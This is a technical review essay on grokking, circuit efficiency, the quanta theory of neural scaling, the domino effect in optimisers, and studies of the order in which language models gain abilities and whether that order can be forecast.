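Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give an explanation that doesn't depend on the volume of parameter space each solution occupies. The usual classification loss keeps increasing the weights even after every training answer is right, while weight decay shrinks them. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces confident answers with small weights. When the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn, the network memorises first and then gradually shifts to the general circuit. In a small simulation, the delay before generalisation disappeared when both circuits learned equally fast, and generalisation never occurred when the general circuit was less efficient.

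A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the data set grows, while the general circuit's efficiency stays the same. If memorising took 1 unit of weight per example and the rule took 500 units in total (invented figures), the two would need the same weight at 500 examples. Varma and colleagues predicted, and then confirmed, that a network that had already grokked would return to memorising if they continued training it on a data set below the critical size. Near the critical size, some networks improved late but only partly, in one case to 83 percent accuracy on new data.

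A defender of the greedy view can reply that the network builds the general circuit while the old one still works, and removes the old one afterwards. According to *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), Nanda and colleagues divided training on modular addition into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. Each of these stages can lower the loss if the loss includes the penalty on large weights. Vaintrob and Rimsky also allowed for overwriting when a network runs short of spare weights, and weight decay penalises every weight.

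Weight decay does seem to matter. Kataria's survey of 384 training set-ups, which *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) summarises, found a sharp boundary near a weight decay of 1.0 between set-ups that grokked and those that did not. In the fitted formula for the delay before grokking, doubling the weight decay shortens the delay by about a third.

Some grokking may involve no memorising. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network that could not memorise its noisy data. It learned one feature and stalled, with a much higher error on new data than on its training data. Then it learned a second feature, and both errors dropped. This is ordinary step-by-step learning, unlike classic grokking, in which the network already fits its training data perfectly before its late improvement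 on new data.

The return to memorising is harder to reconcile with the greedy view. The network already had a general circuit that fitted every remaining example, and training dismantled it because a more efficient one had become available. This is still consistent with the claim that training goes downhill, but it contradicts the claim that working circuits last, at least under weight decay. It is unclear how much this matters outside such experiments. *Deep learning as program synthesis* accepts weight decay as the cause of grokking but doubts how far the explanation extends.

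### Simple programs on the way to complex ones

Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* suggests a way to join the two views. It starts from the fact that the loss is simple as a function of a network's outputs instead of its weights. With squared error, moving every output halfway to its target in a straight line cuts the loss to a quarter, and the loss falls at every step. Any obstacle must therefore come from how the weights produce the outputs, since there may be no path through the weights that keeps the outputs close to that line.

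Furman proposes that gradient descent can move between programs in a network when they share parts, and that simpler programs lie on the way to more complex ones. Gradient descent would then reach simple programs first because they are close to where it starts, and build later ones from them. This would explain why networks learn in stages and favor simple solutions, without requiring a search through all programs, which would be impossible.

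He calls the idea "speculative and imprecise". One difficulty is that nobody has defined a space of programs inside a continuous space of weights. If the weights change smoothly from one algorithm to another, there is no obvious point where one ends and the other begins. In the comments, he guesses that random sampling of weights may be "like 80% of the story".

The proposal also can't hold for every task. It fits staircase functions well, but a network learning a parity has no simpler useful program to learn first.

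### Where the predictions differ

Parities separate the two views most clearly. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six inputs out of 100. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so a Bayesian learner considering all of them would almost certainly identify the right six inputs after 40 examples. The leap measure predicts that SGD needs on the order of ten billion steps. Furman adds the example of *pseudorandom functions*, which short programs can compute but no fast test can distinguish from random ones. A network with random weights would occasionally compute one, but if SGD could learn them quickly, it would break the cryptography that depends on them.

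Training history provides another test, because if only volume matters, networks that finish training on the same data should end up alike, whatever they learned before. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, a network that already used the hard bands kept some of its reliance on them after an easy feature became available, as the greedy view predicts. The networks that returned to memorising did not keep their earlier solution. They trained with weight decay, so the effect of earlier learning may depend on whether the training recipe lets a network forget.

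Redundancy is a weaker test than Vaintrob and Rimsky supposed. Each of their two image tasks has an effective dimension of about 100, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 50. With 60,000 images, the size of the standard digit training set, a second circuit would have to lower the average loss by about $50 \times \log(60{,}000)/60{,}000 \approx 0.009$ to be worth its complexity. In their toy calculation it lowers the loss by 0.21, so a Bayesian learner would also have learned both circuits.

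A cleaner experiment would give a small network a task with two solutions like those in the example with 15 and 20 bits. Pakman and colleagues' counting method could estimate how many weight settings implement each solution. If more settings implement the compact solution but SGD keeps finding the other, then the training path determines which one the network learns.

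## Do frequent skills come first, and why do some wait for others?

Most of the experiments so far gave a network one task and checked which solution it learned. A language model has to learn many skills at once, such as closing brackets, adding numbers and recalling capital cities, and some of these help it predict its training text far more often than others. The *quanta* theory predicts that models learn the most frequently used skills first.

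The theory began as an explanation of *scaling laws*, which relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training. Over a wide range of sizes, the loss above some floor follows a *power law*, so each doubling in size reduces that excess by the same factor. But some abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reconciles the two by treating the smooth curve as the sum of many small jumps.

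### From separate skills to a smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues assume that prediction breaks down into discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, the quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. A well-trained model acquires the most useful ones first. They also assume that the frequency of use follows a power law, so that the $k$-th most common quantum matters for a share of predictions

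$$p_k \propto \frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}}.$$

If each prediction depends on a single quantum, and every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount where it applies, the loss that remains after $n$ quanta is proportional to the total frequency of the others:

$$\sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha\, n^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the most common quantum accounts for 61 percent of predictions, the next for 15 percent and the third for 7 percent. A model with ten quanta lacks the required one for 5.8 percent of predictions, a model with a hundred for 0.6 percent, and a model with a thousand for 0.06 percent. The loss therefore follows a power law even though each quantum is learned abruptly.

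If each quantum takes up the same number of weights, the loss falls as model size to the power $-\alpha$. For training time, Michaud and colleagues suggest that learning a quantum takes a number of steps proportional to $1/p_k$, because a rarer skill contributes less to the gradient. With $\alpha=1$, the tenth quantum is a hundred times rarer than the first and takes a hundred times as long to learn. After $S$ steps the model has learned about $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta, so the loss falls like $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, more slowly than it falls with model size.

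This ordering is simpler than the one the low-hanging-fruit prior implies, because it treats all quanta as equally hard. A common skill that requires a network to find many inputs together would be learned later than its frequency suggests. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) accounts for difficulty by placing barriers of different heights between a model and its next skill. More useful quanta still tend to come first, but the power law follows from the barriers. Waiting times follow a power law if each extra unit of height makes a barrier rarer by one fixed factor and slower to cross by another.

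In *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution*, Ari Brill tries to explain where the skill frequencies come from. Brill uses percolation theory, the physics of how randomly linked points form clusters, to argue that natural data can fall into discrete clusters whose sizes follow a power law.

### Five hundred parities

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 sparse parity tasks, where partial solutions get no credit. Each input had a marker identifying the task, followed by 100 bits, and the answer was the parity of three bits specific to that task. Task frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha=0.4$.

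Each task's loss stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. When the researchers varied the networks' width, the results were noisier, possibly because the starting weights influenced which tasks a network learned.

This confirms that the theory is consistent, but the data was designed to have the structure the theory requires. The networks also trained with Adam, whereas the argument that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency applies to plain SGD.

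### The domino effect

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with Adam on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the expected ten times, and the network started to make rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one. Liu and colleagues named this pattern the *domino effect*.

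To find the cause, they replaced the network with a *Geometry model*, in which each skill is a direction in weight space and the skill level $s$ is the distance moved along it. The loss is the sum of $p_i(1-s_i)^2$ over the skills. They used 1,000 weights and two skills at right angles, so learning one did not help or harm the other. Unlike the parity loss, this loss has no plateaus of its own.

With plain SGD, the time to learn the rare skill was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. With *SignGD*, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the slope only to choose the direction, the rare skill took at most about twice as long as the common one, however rare it was. Adam, which divides each weight's average recent slope by the slope's typical recent size, fell between the two. It becomes SignGD if it uses only the current slope.

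An example with four weights shows what happens. The top two rows give the changes that each skill calls for:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common skill | +0.9 | −0.9 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Rare skill | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| SGD step | +1.0 | −0.8 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| SignGD step | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The SGD step is the sum of the two rows above it, so it improves both skills. The SignGD step has the same signs as the common skill's row. Two weights move the way the rare skill requires and two move the opposite way, so the network makes no progress on the rare skill. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's row shrinks to zero and SignGD follows the rare skill's signs instead, with steps as large as before. The rare skill then takes as long to learn as the common one did, so the network finishes learning it after twice the time.

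The effect depends on the skills sharing weights. Liu and colleagues tested a loss with four terms, each ten times smaller than the one before. When each term depended on its own weight, SignGD reduced all four at the same pace. When each term depended on a mixture of all four weights, SignGD reduced them one after another. SGD's behavior didn't change between the two cases.

Something similar happened in real networks trained to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99 percent of the time. Across 100 random starts, ordinary networks clearly learned to square one number before the other, while networks with a separate part for each number did not.

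### Competing for the same weights

Liu and colleagues summarise this competition in a *Resource model*. If $u_i$ is the share of skill $i$ that the network has not yet learned, then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}.$$

Here $\eta$ is an effective learning rate. The numerator measures how strongly a skill pulls on the weights, and the fraction is that skill's share of the total pull. The constant $N_0$ stands for movement wasted on noise.

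Dividing both sides by $p_i u_i$ leaves a right-hand side that is the same for every skill. The quantity $\ln(u_i)/p_i$ therefore changes at the same rate for all of them, and since every $u_i$ starts at 1,

$$u_1^{1/p_1} = u_2^{1/p_2} = u_3^{1/p_3} = \dots$$

at all times. Suppose the common skill has frequency 0.9 and the rare one 0.1. When the common skill is 99 percent learned, $u_1=0.01$, so

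$$u_2 = 0.01^{\,0.1/0.9} \approx 0.60,$$

and the rare skill is about 40 percent learned. At these frequencies the second domino is well on its way down before the first has landed.

Gradient flow in the Geometry model obeys the same relation, because each $u_i$ then shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to $p_i$. The two methods pass through the same combinations of skill levels and differ only in how long they take. In the Resource model without waste, the unlearned shares add up to a total that falls at a constant rate, so the rare skill speeds up as the common one nears completion. The times below are for learning 99 percent of a skill:

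| Frequencies | Rare skill learned when common skill is at 99% | Rare time ÷ common time, gradient flow | Rare time ÷ common time, Resource model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 40% | 9 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 5% | 99 | 1.9 |

A strict sequence therefore requires very unequal frequencies. In simulations with up to ten skills, Liu and colleagues saw a clear domino effect only among the first few skills, and only under steep power laws. Noise also weakens the effect. They found that $N_0$ rises with a higher learning rate or smaller batches, and setting it to 0.1 raises the ratio in the middle row from 1.4 to 3.5.

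In the extreme case, where each skill is far rarer than the last and nothing is wasted, the network completes the $n$-th skill after $n$ equal periods. With $\alpha=1$, the tenth skill takes ten times as long as the first, compared with a hundred times under the rule of Michaud and colleagues. The loss should then fall as fast with training steps as with model size. If the exponent for size is 0.34, the domino account predicts 0.34 for steps and the original quanta theory predicts 0.25. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of scaling reported 0.28, but a later analysis of the same data gave 0.37, so it isn't yet clear which prediction is more accurate. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on the 500 parities with versions of Adam that performed well, the exponents tended to fall between the two predictions.

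Frequency may not determine which skill a network learns first. In a simulation of the Geometry model with 10 weights and 40 skills, the Lion optimiser learned some skills completely and failed at others, sometimes missing common skills while mastering rarer ones. This shows that an optimiser can learn rarer skills before common ones, but Lion may not do so in language models.

### Skills that need other skills

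A network can also learn a skill later because it builds on another skill. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally frequent tasks: computing the parity of bits 1 and 2, of bits 3 and 4, and of all four bits. The network started to learn the four-bit parity just as it perfected the two-bit ones.

Competition alone could explain this, since the four-bit parity has a weaker slope at first. To test this, the researchers replaced it with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard by itself but doesn't let the network reuse the other answers. The network learned the replacement much later, so it must have somehow used the two-bit parities to compute the original four-bit parity, as in a staircase function.

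In Vaintrob and Rimsky's account of the low-hanging-fruit prior, each circuit changes what is easy to learn next. In the two-skill domino effect, the common skill only stops interfering with the rare one and contributes nothing to it. The order in which a network learned its skills looks much the same in both cases, so only a control such as the one with bits 5 to 8 can tell them apart.

A network can also learn a common skill after a rare one if the common skill depends on the rare one. Liu and colleagues added such dependence to the Resource model by multiplying a skill's rate of learning by a factor that stays small until the network has learned that skill's prerequisites. In one simulated chain, the rarest skill was learned first and the most common last. Michaud and colleagues had treated quanta as independent, but they acknowledged that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic.

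### Looking for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia language models on about 10 million tokens. They excluded the largest model, which did not fit the trend, and found that loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. Under the quanta theory, that exponent means that halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta.

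The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, as it would if each depended on a single quantum. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most predictions depend on many quanta, but that makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve. Even the sharp drops might be noise, since the researchers had only one training run for each size. They thought discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption.

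They also searched for the quanta directly. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, they computed the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each weight. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that these indicate a shared mechanism. In one of the 400 groups, the tokens all continued a numbered sequence. Many but not all of the groups made sense, and most contained predictions of a single token. The groups give examples of a skill but don't reveal the circuit behind it.

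The sizes of the groups fell off with rank with an exponent of about −1.24, and the theory predicted −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the figures are compatible, but the test is very weak because the two exponents have very different implications. Halving the reducible loss would take about 18 times as many quanta if −1.24 were correct, and 4,200 times as many if −1.08 were.

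### Scaling laws without quanta

A more recent test supports the theory's account of how model size and data interact. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion weights, repeatedly on the same 100 to 400 million tokens. Extra data helped the larger models more. Under the standard Chinchilla formula, it should help every model equally, because the formula adds separate penalties for a small model and for scarce data.

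Michaud's 2026 restatement of the theory leads to a formula in which model size and data jointly limit the number of skills. The formula has one fewer adjustable constant than Chinchilla's, but its typical error was 0.0125, compared with 0.0265 for Chinchilla's. A modified version with an extra constant for how sharply one limit takes over from the other reduced the error to 0.0080. These results are good evidence that size and data act as a joint bottleneck, but weaker evidence for quanta because, as Xu and colleagues note, other researchers derived the same limiting behaviour from a theory of what models can express. The formula also describes only the final loss, so fitting it doesn't test the order in which skills are learned.

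The loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks on a randomly linked network of about 8,000 points. The data contained no power law, and no point was much more common than the others, yet the loss followed power laws in both model size and amount of data. This removes one reason for believing in quanta, but it can't be used to predict which transitions a model learns first.

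Another explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, though the overlap causes some interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that when a toy model represented only the most common features, its loss depended on the feature frequencies, much as the quanta theory predicts. When the model represented all the features, its loss was inversely proportional to its width $m$ for a wide range of frequencies, because the average squared overlap between many directions packed into $m$ dimensions is about $1/m$.

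In four families of real language models, the loss fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. If this explanation is right, a larger model mostly represents the same features more cleanly instead of adding new ones. Liu, Liu and Gore did not study how the loss changes during training, so their theory doesn't predict which features a model learns first. It also treats individual tokens as features, which leaves open whether a model learns more complex skills one by one.

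The rival theory that does imply an order comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They start from the fact that words far apart in a text are less correlated than neighbouring words. If the correlation at distance $n$ shrinks like $n^{-\beta}$, and a sample of $P$ tokens measures correlations with an error of about $1/\sqrt P$, a model can detect them only up to a distance

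$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

With $\beta=1$, four times as much text would double that distance. The uncertainty about the next word, above its floor, falls with the length $n$ of usable context as $n^{-\gamma}$, so the loss should fall as a power of the amount of data, with exponent $\gamma/(2\beta)$. This prediction matched the measured curves for two types of transformer on short stories and Wikipedia articles, without any constants fitted to those curves. Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate $\gamma$ from trained models, because counting long word sequences directly is infeasible, but different architectures gave consistent values.

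Their theory predicts that models learn short-range patterns before long-range ones as the amount of data grows. Applying this to a single training run requires assuming that a model partway through its data resembles one trained fully on a smaller set. Under that assumption, their theory and the quanta theory disagree about skills that are used constantly but depend on distant words, such as working out which character "she" refers to when the name appeared several paragraphs earlier. Such a skill should come early according to the quanta theory, because it is used often, but late according to theirs, because it spans a long distance.

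## Can the order in which language models gain abilities be predicted?

Some theories rank skills by how often they are used, and others by how far apart the relevant words are. Both predict that a model will learn single-word frequencies first, because these help with every prediction and need no context. After "a cup of", a model that knew only these frequencies would predict "the", the most common word in English. A model that knew only word pairs would also predict "the", because "of the" is so common. Predicting "tea" or "coffee" requires a longer sequence.

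### From single words to longer sequences

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) looked for this progression in 1,418 *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Most were transformers, but some used two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to words in ordinary sentences with counts of how often each word appeared in its training text, how often it followed the previous word, and so on up to sequences of five words.

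Every model's predictions first came to resemble single-word frequencies, then moved away from them towards the frequencies of word pairs, and then towards those of longer sequences. Transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models trained on the same text in the same order made predictions that correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards. Sequence length doesn't depend on when a model learns something, so using it to measure difficulty doesn't make this evidence for "easy first" circular.

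The timing of the stages was less regular than their order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the stages earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models the smaller one went through them earlier.

The early stages also leave traces. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than five-word sequences justified. Michaelov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chang and Bergen, who found that circuits for predicting from word pairs persist throughout training but become less effective and less distinct. Vaintrob and Rimsky would expect this, since they think most early circuits survive.

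Word sequences stop being a good guide to a model's predictions at about the point where the more interesting abilities begin to appear. At the peak of the single-word stage, word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity of meaning between a word and its context together explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation in a model's predictions. For the largest models, the share later fell to just over half.

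### Breakthroughs under a smooth loss curve

After the first stages, the average loss falls so smoothly that it gives little sign of what a model is learning. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss in two ways to look for sudden changes. They followed each token separately, and they divided each change in its loss among directions in weight space:

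$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \left(g_b\,\Delta_b + \tfrac12 h_b\,\Delta_b^2\right).$$

Here $\Delta_b$ is how far the weights moved along direction $b$, and $g_b$ and $h_b$ are the slope and curvature of the loss on token $x$ in that direction. The directions were top Hessian eigenvectors from checkpoints throughout the run. The researchers then grouped tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

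The first test used a network with 9 million weights that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that needed a carry, which made up at most 51 percent of any group. When the loss was split by direction, carries made up 97 percent of one group. About 36 percent of these new groups had a breakthrough after the average loss had gone flat, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

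In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the groups often matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the final labels partly by hand. A jump along one direction may not be a new ability, since the model's total loss on those tokens may barely change. The method also needs checkpoints from the whole training run to choose its directions, so it finds breakthroughs only after they have happened.

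### Ten runs of the same model

If chance decided the order of learning, nobody could predict it from earlier models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested the role of chance with ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data.

The runs mostly followed the same course. Scores began to rise after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. By about 10,000 steps, linear probes could extract grammatical and semantic information from the models' internal activity nearly as well as they ever would. In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest model size, the loss spiked and accuracy dropped sharply.

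Individual answers were much less consistent. On two sets of science questions, chance-corrected agreement between runs fell from about 0.7 at step 1,000 to about 0.5 later in training. If four options are equally popular, 0.5 means two runs choose the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the early agreement was high only because the untrained models all favoured the same wrong answers.

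They also tried to predict a run's final score from statistics of its weights, such as their size and spread. They could identify the two failures using the whole run, but with only part of it they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so a forecast would save little training.

### The implicit curriculum

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of the order in which language models gain abilities. It proposes the *Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis*, which holds that models acquire skills in a stable order and learn combined skills after their parts. The researchers wrote 91 small tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. A composite task chains simple ones, such as translating "hello" into French and putting the result in capitals.

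They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion weights from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia), using about 20 checkpoints per model. These covered the first trillion tokens of training, except for the Pythia models, whose training ended at 300 billion. A task's *emergence point* was the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold, usually 80 percent. The order was roughly as follows:

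| Stage | Example input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Changing case | b | B |
| Changing word forms | run | running |
| Translation and facts | hello | bonjour |
| Several steps of arithmetic | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 |

Models also learned early to work out whom a pronoun refers to in simple cases. The prompts demonstrated each task with worked examples, which may have affected the order. A model that can't yet pick up a pattern from its prompt would fail all such tasks, so the ability to copy and continue patterns had to come first.

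To compare two models, Liu and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the tasks emerge in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Size seems to have mattered more than family in some cases. The OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights correlated at 0.92 with a Pythia model of similar size, but at only 0.72 with the 13-billion-weight version of OLMo-2.

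Composite tasks mostly emerged after their parts. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either part. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in 3 it emerged before both. The paper lists only 38 composite tasks, so it is unclear what the 76 cases are. The three strongest exceptions all involved giving a first letter. The simple version of that task uses a whole sentence, while the composite versions use a single word, so the simple version may have been harder.

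### How much of the agreement is about order?

The order in which language models gain abilities is less predictable than the correlations in Liu and colleagues' study suggest. If a model never passed the threshold on a task, they ranked that task as tied for last, so two models that fail at the same tasks appear to gain abilities in a similar order.

Suppose two models learn the same 50 of 100 tasks in unrelated orders, and both fail at the other 50. If the failed tasks are tied for last place, the rank correlation between the two orders is still 0.86. If both models fail at the same 20 tasks instead, it is 0.48. The published correlations may therefore partly reflect which tasks a model can do at all. That would also explain why models of similar size agree so well.

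Another result in the paper points the same way. Liu and colleagues also tried relative thresholds, which count a task as learned when accuracy reaches a set fraction of that model's own best score:

| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Accuracy of 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
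| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

A relative threshold gives even a weak model an emergence point on most tasks, so far fewer tasks tie for last place. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the drop to noise added by relative thresholds. For example, a model whose best score is 4 percent reaches half of it at 2 percent, a score that doesn't measure competence. Both explanations are plausible, and comparing only the tasks that both models eventually master would help to distinguish them.

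The checkpoints are also far apart. Twenty checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion tokens apart, although the paper gives the spacing as about 20 billion. In the PolyPythias runs, much of the basic learning happened between 2 and 20 billion tokens. Many simple tasks could emerge one after another in that period and still share a checkpoint in this paper. A tie between a composite task and its parts counts as correct order, because the composite task only has to emerge no earlier than its parts.

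Some tasks also have very few questions. One logic task has 12 true-or-false questions. A model that guesses has about a 2 percent chance of getting at least 10 right, and about a one in three chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts. Requiring three good checkpoints in a row mostly removes this problem, and the mean correlation stays at 0.79.

Parts emerge before their composites clearly more often than chance would predict. If the three tasks emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last in about 25 of 76 cases and first in another 25, but it came first in only 3. This doesn't show that learning the parts helps a model learn the composite. For example, a model that translates correctly 85 percent of the time and capitalises correctly 90 percent of the time gets both right 76.5 percent of the time if the errors are independent, so it passes the 80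 percent threshold on each part but not on the composite. Showing that the parts help would take a control like the one in the earlier parity experiment, an equally hard task that can't reuse the parts.

For the simple tasks, Liu and colleagues measure ease only by the order in which models learn them. They didn't count how often the training text calls for a capital city or a plural, so the study can't test whether models learn frequent skills first. They cite Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2025), who found that models learn mathematical skills in an order that correlates with the school curriculum. The curriculum is a measure of difficulty that is independent of the models, although easier mathematics may also be more common in the training text.

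### Predicting learning curves from internal activity

In the same study, Liu and colleagues predicted how accuracy on a composite task changes during training without testing the checkpoints on that task. They did this by comparing the model's internal activity across tasks. For each task, they averaged the activity just before the model answered to get a list of numbers called a *function vector*. If two tasks have similar function vectors, the model presumably handles them in similar ways, so their learning curves may also be similar.

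To predict the curve for a held-out task $c$, they combined the measured accuracies of other tasks at the same checkpoint $t$:

$$\hat a_c(t) = \sum_j w_j\,a_j(t),$$

with weights $w_j$ that depend on how similar the function vectors are. For the 26 held-out composite tasks, the average $R^2$ ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. ($R^2$ is 1 when the predicted and actual curves have exactly the same shape.) The prediction was nearly perfect for translating French into English capitals, at 0.99.

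The comparison set included tasks similar to that one, such as translating French into lower-case English and Spanish into upper-case English. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error rose from about 11 to 24 percentage points. They take this to mean that combining skills involves something that the curves for the separate skills don't capture.

The change barely affected $R^2$, which averaged 0.75 before and 0.69 after. This $R^2$ is a squared correlation, which ignores the height of a curve. If a prediction rises from 0 to 40 percent while actual accuracy rises in step from 0 to 80 percent, $R^2$ is still 1. Most learning curves rise, so even poorly chosen comparison tasks can produce a high $R^2$, which makes the error in percentage points the better measure.

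This method can't predict accuracy before a training run. The formula estimates accuracy on the held-out task at checkpoint $t$ from the other tasks' accuracies at the same checkpoint, so it can't be applied to checkpoints the model hasn't reached. The function vectors also come only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so some version of the model must already be able to do the held-out task, at least occasionally.

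Researchers can forecast the order in which the next model will gain abilities from the order in earlier models. This doesn't require function vectors, and the correlations suggest that it would work fairly well between models of similar size. The largest model in the study has 13 billion weights, so it is uncertain how well the order carries over to the much larger models that leading companies now train.

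### One circuit as a warning of another

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicts an ability before it emerges, but only one ability and only in small models. The ability is *induction*, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "X7" has appeared and the model then sees another "X", it should predict "7". Transformers usually do this with two attention heads. A *previous-token head* records which token came just before each position. An *induction head* in a later layer uses that record to find what followed "X" last time.

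Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The runs acquired it in almost exactly the order in which their previous-token heads formed (rank correlation 0.977), which gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15 percent of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, when induction was already appearing.

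Howe then applied the same forecasting rule to new runs. The forecast interval, 300 steps wide, contained the true date of induction in 10 of 10 runs of a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. The rule failed when the learning rate or batch size changed, because the gap between the two heads grew or shrank. A proportional rule did better. Across 80 runs, the warning typically came 84 percent of the way to induction, so multiplying the date of the warning by 1.19 predicted the date of induction.

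Howe also looked for false alarms by training networks that could never learn induction. In the first language, a previous-token head is useful only for induction. When Howe removed all repetition from the text, the head never formed, so there were no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which the previous token directly helps to predict the next one, and the head formed in all ten networks that couldn't learn induction. A stricter rule, which also required repeated text to become slightly easier to predict, gave no false alarms.

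The previous-token head also formed before induction in public models, specifically five versions of Pythia and two generations of OLMo. All five Pythia versions learned induction after about 2.1 billion tokens. This fits an equation by Aoyama and Wilcox that uses the batch size, training sequence length and word-pair statistics to predict when induction forms. The equation can be used before training starts, but its prediction is the same for every random seed.

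However, an emergence point marks only when a model first shows an ability, which it can later lose. For example, the induction score of the Pythia model with 70 million weights later fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

Developers usually want to forecast scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions, and each benchmark draws on many skills. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers rarely predict what a model will do before they train it. The main exception is the loss, which scaling laws predict well. Biderman and colleagues also cite a finding that a model's checkpoints from partway through training are better predictors of what it will memorise than smaller, fully trained models are.

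Researchers often predict a larger model's loss and then convert that loss into a task score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another with a different set-up, including a different number of answer choices.

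Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, replied that forecasts work better without the intermediate step. They predict accuracy $Q$ directly from the training compute $C$:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that guessing scores zero. Suppose a model's score $Q$ is 50 percent, so that $-\ln Q$ is 0.69, and the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.25 (an invented value). With 16 times the compute, $-\ln Q$ halves to 0.35 and the score rises to 71 percent.

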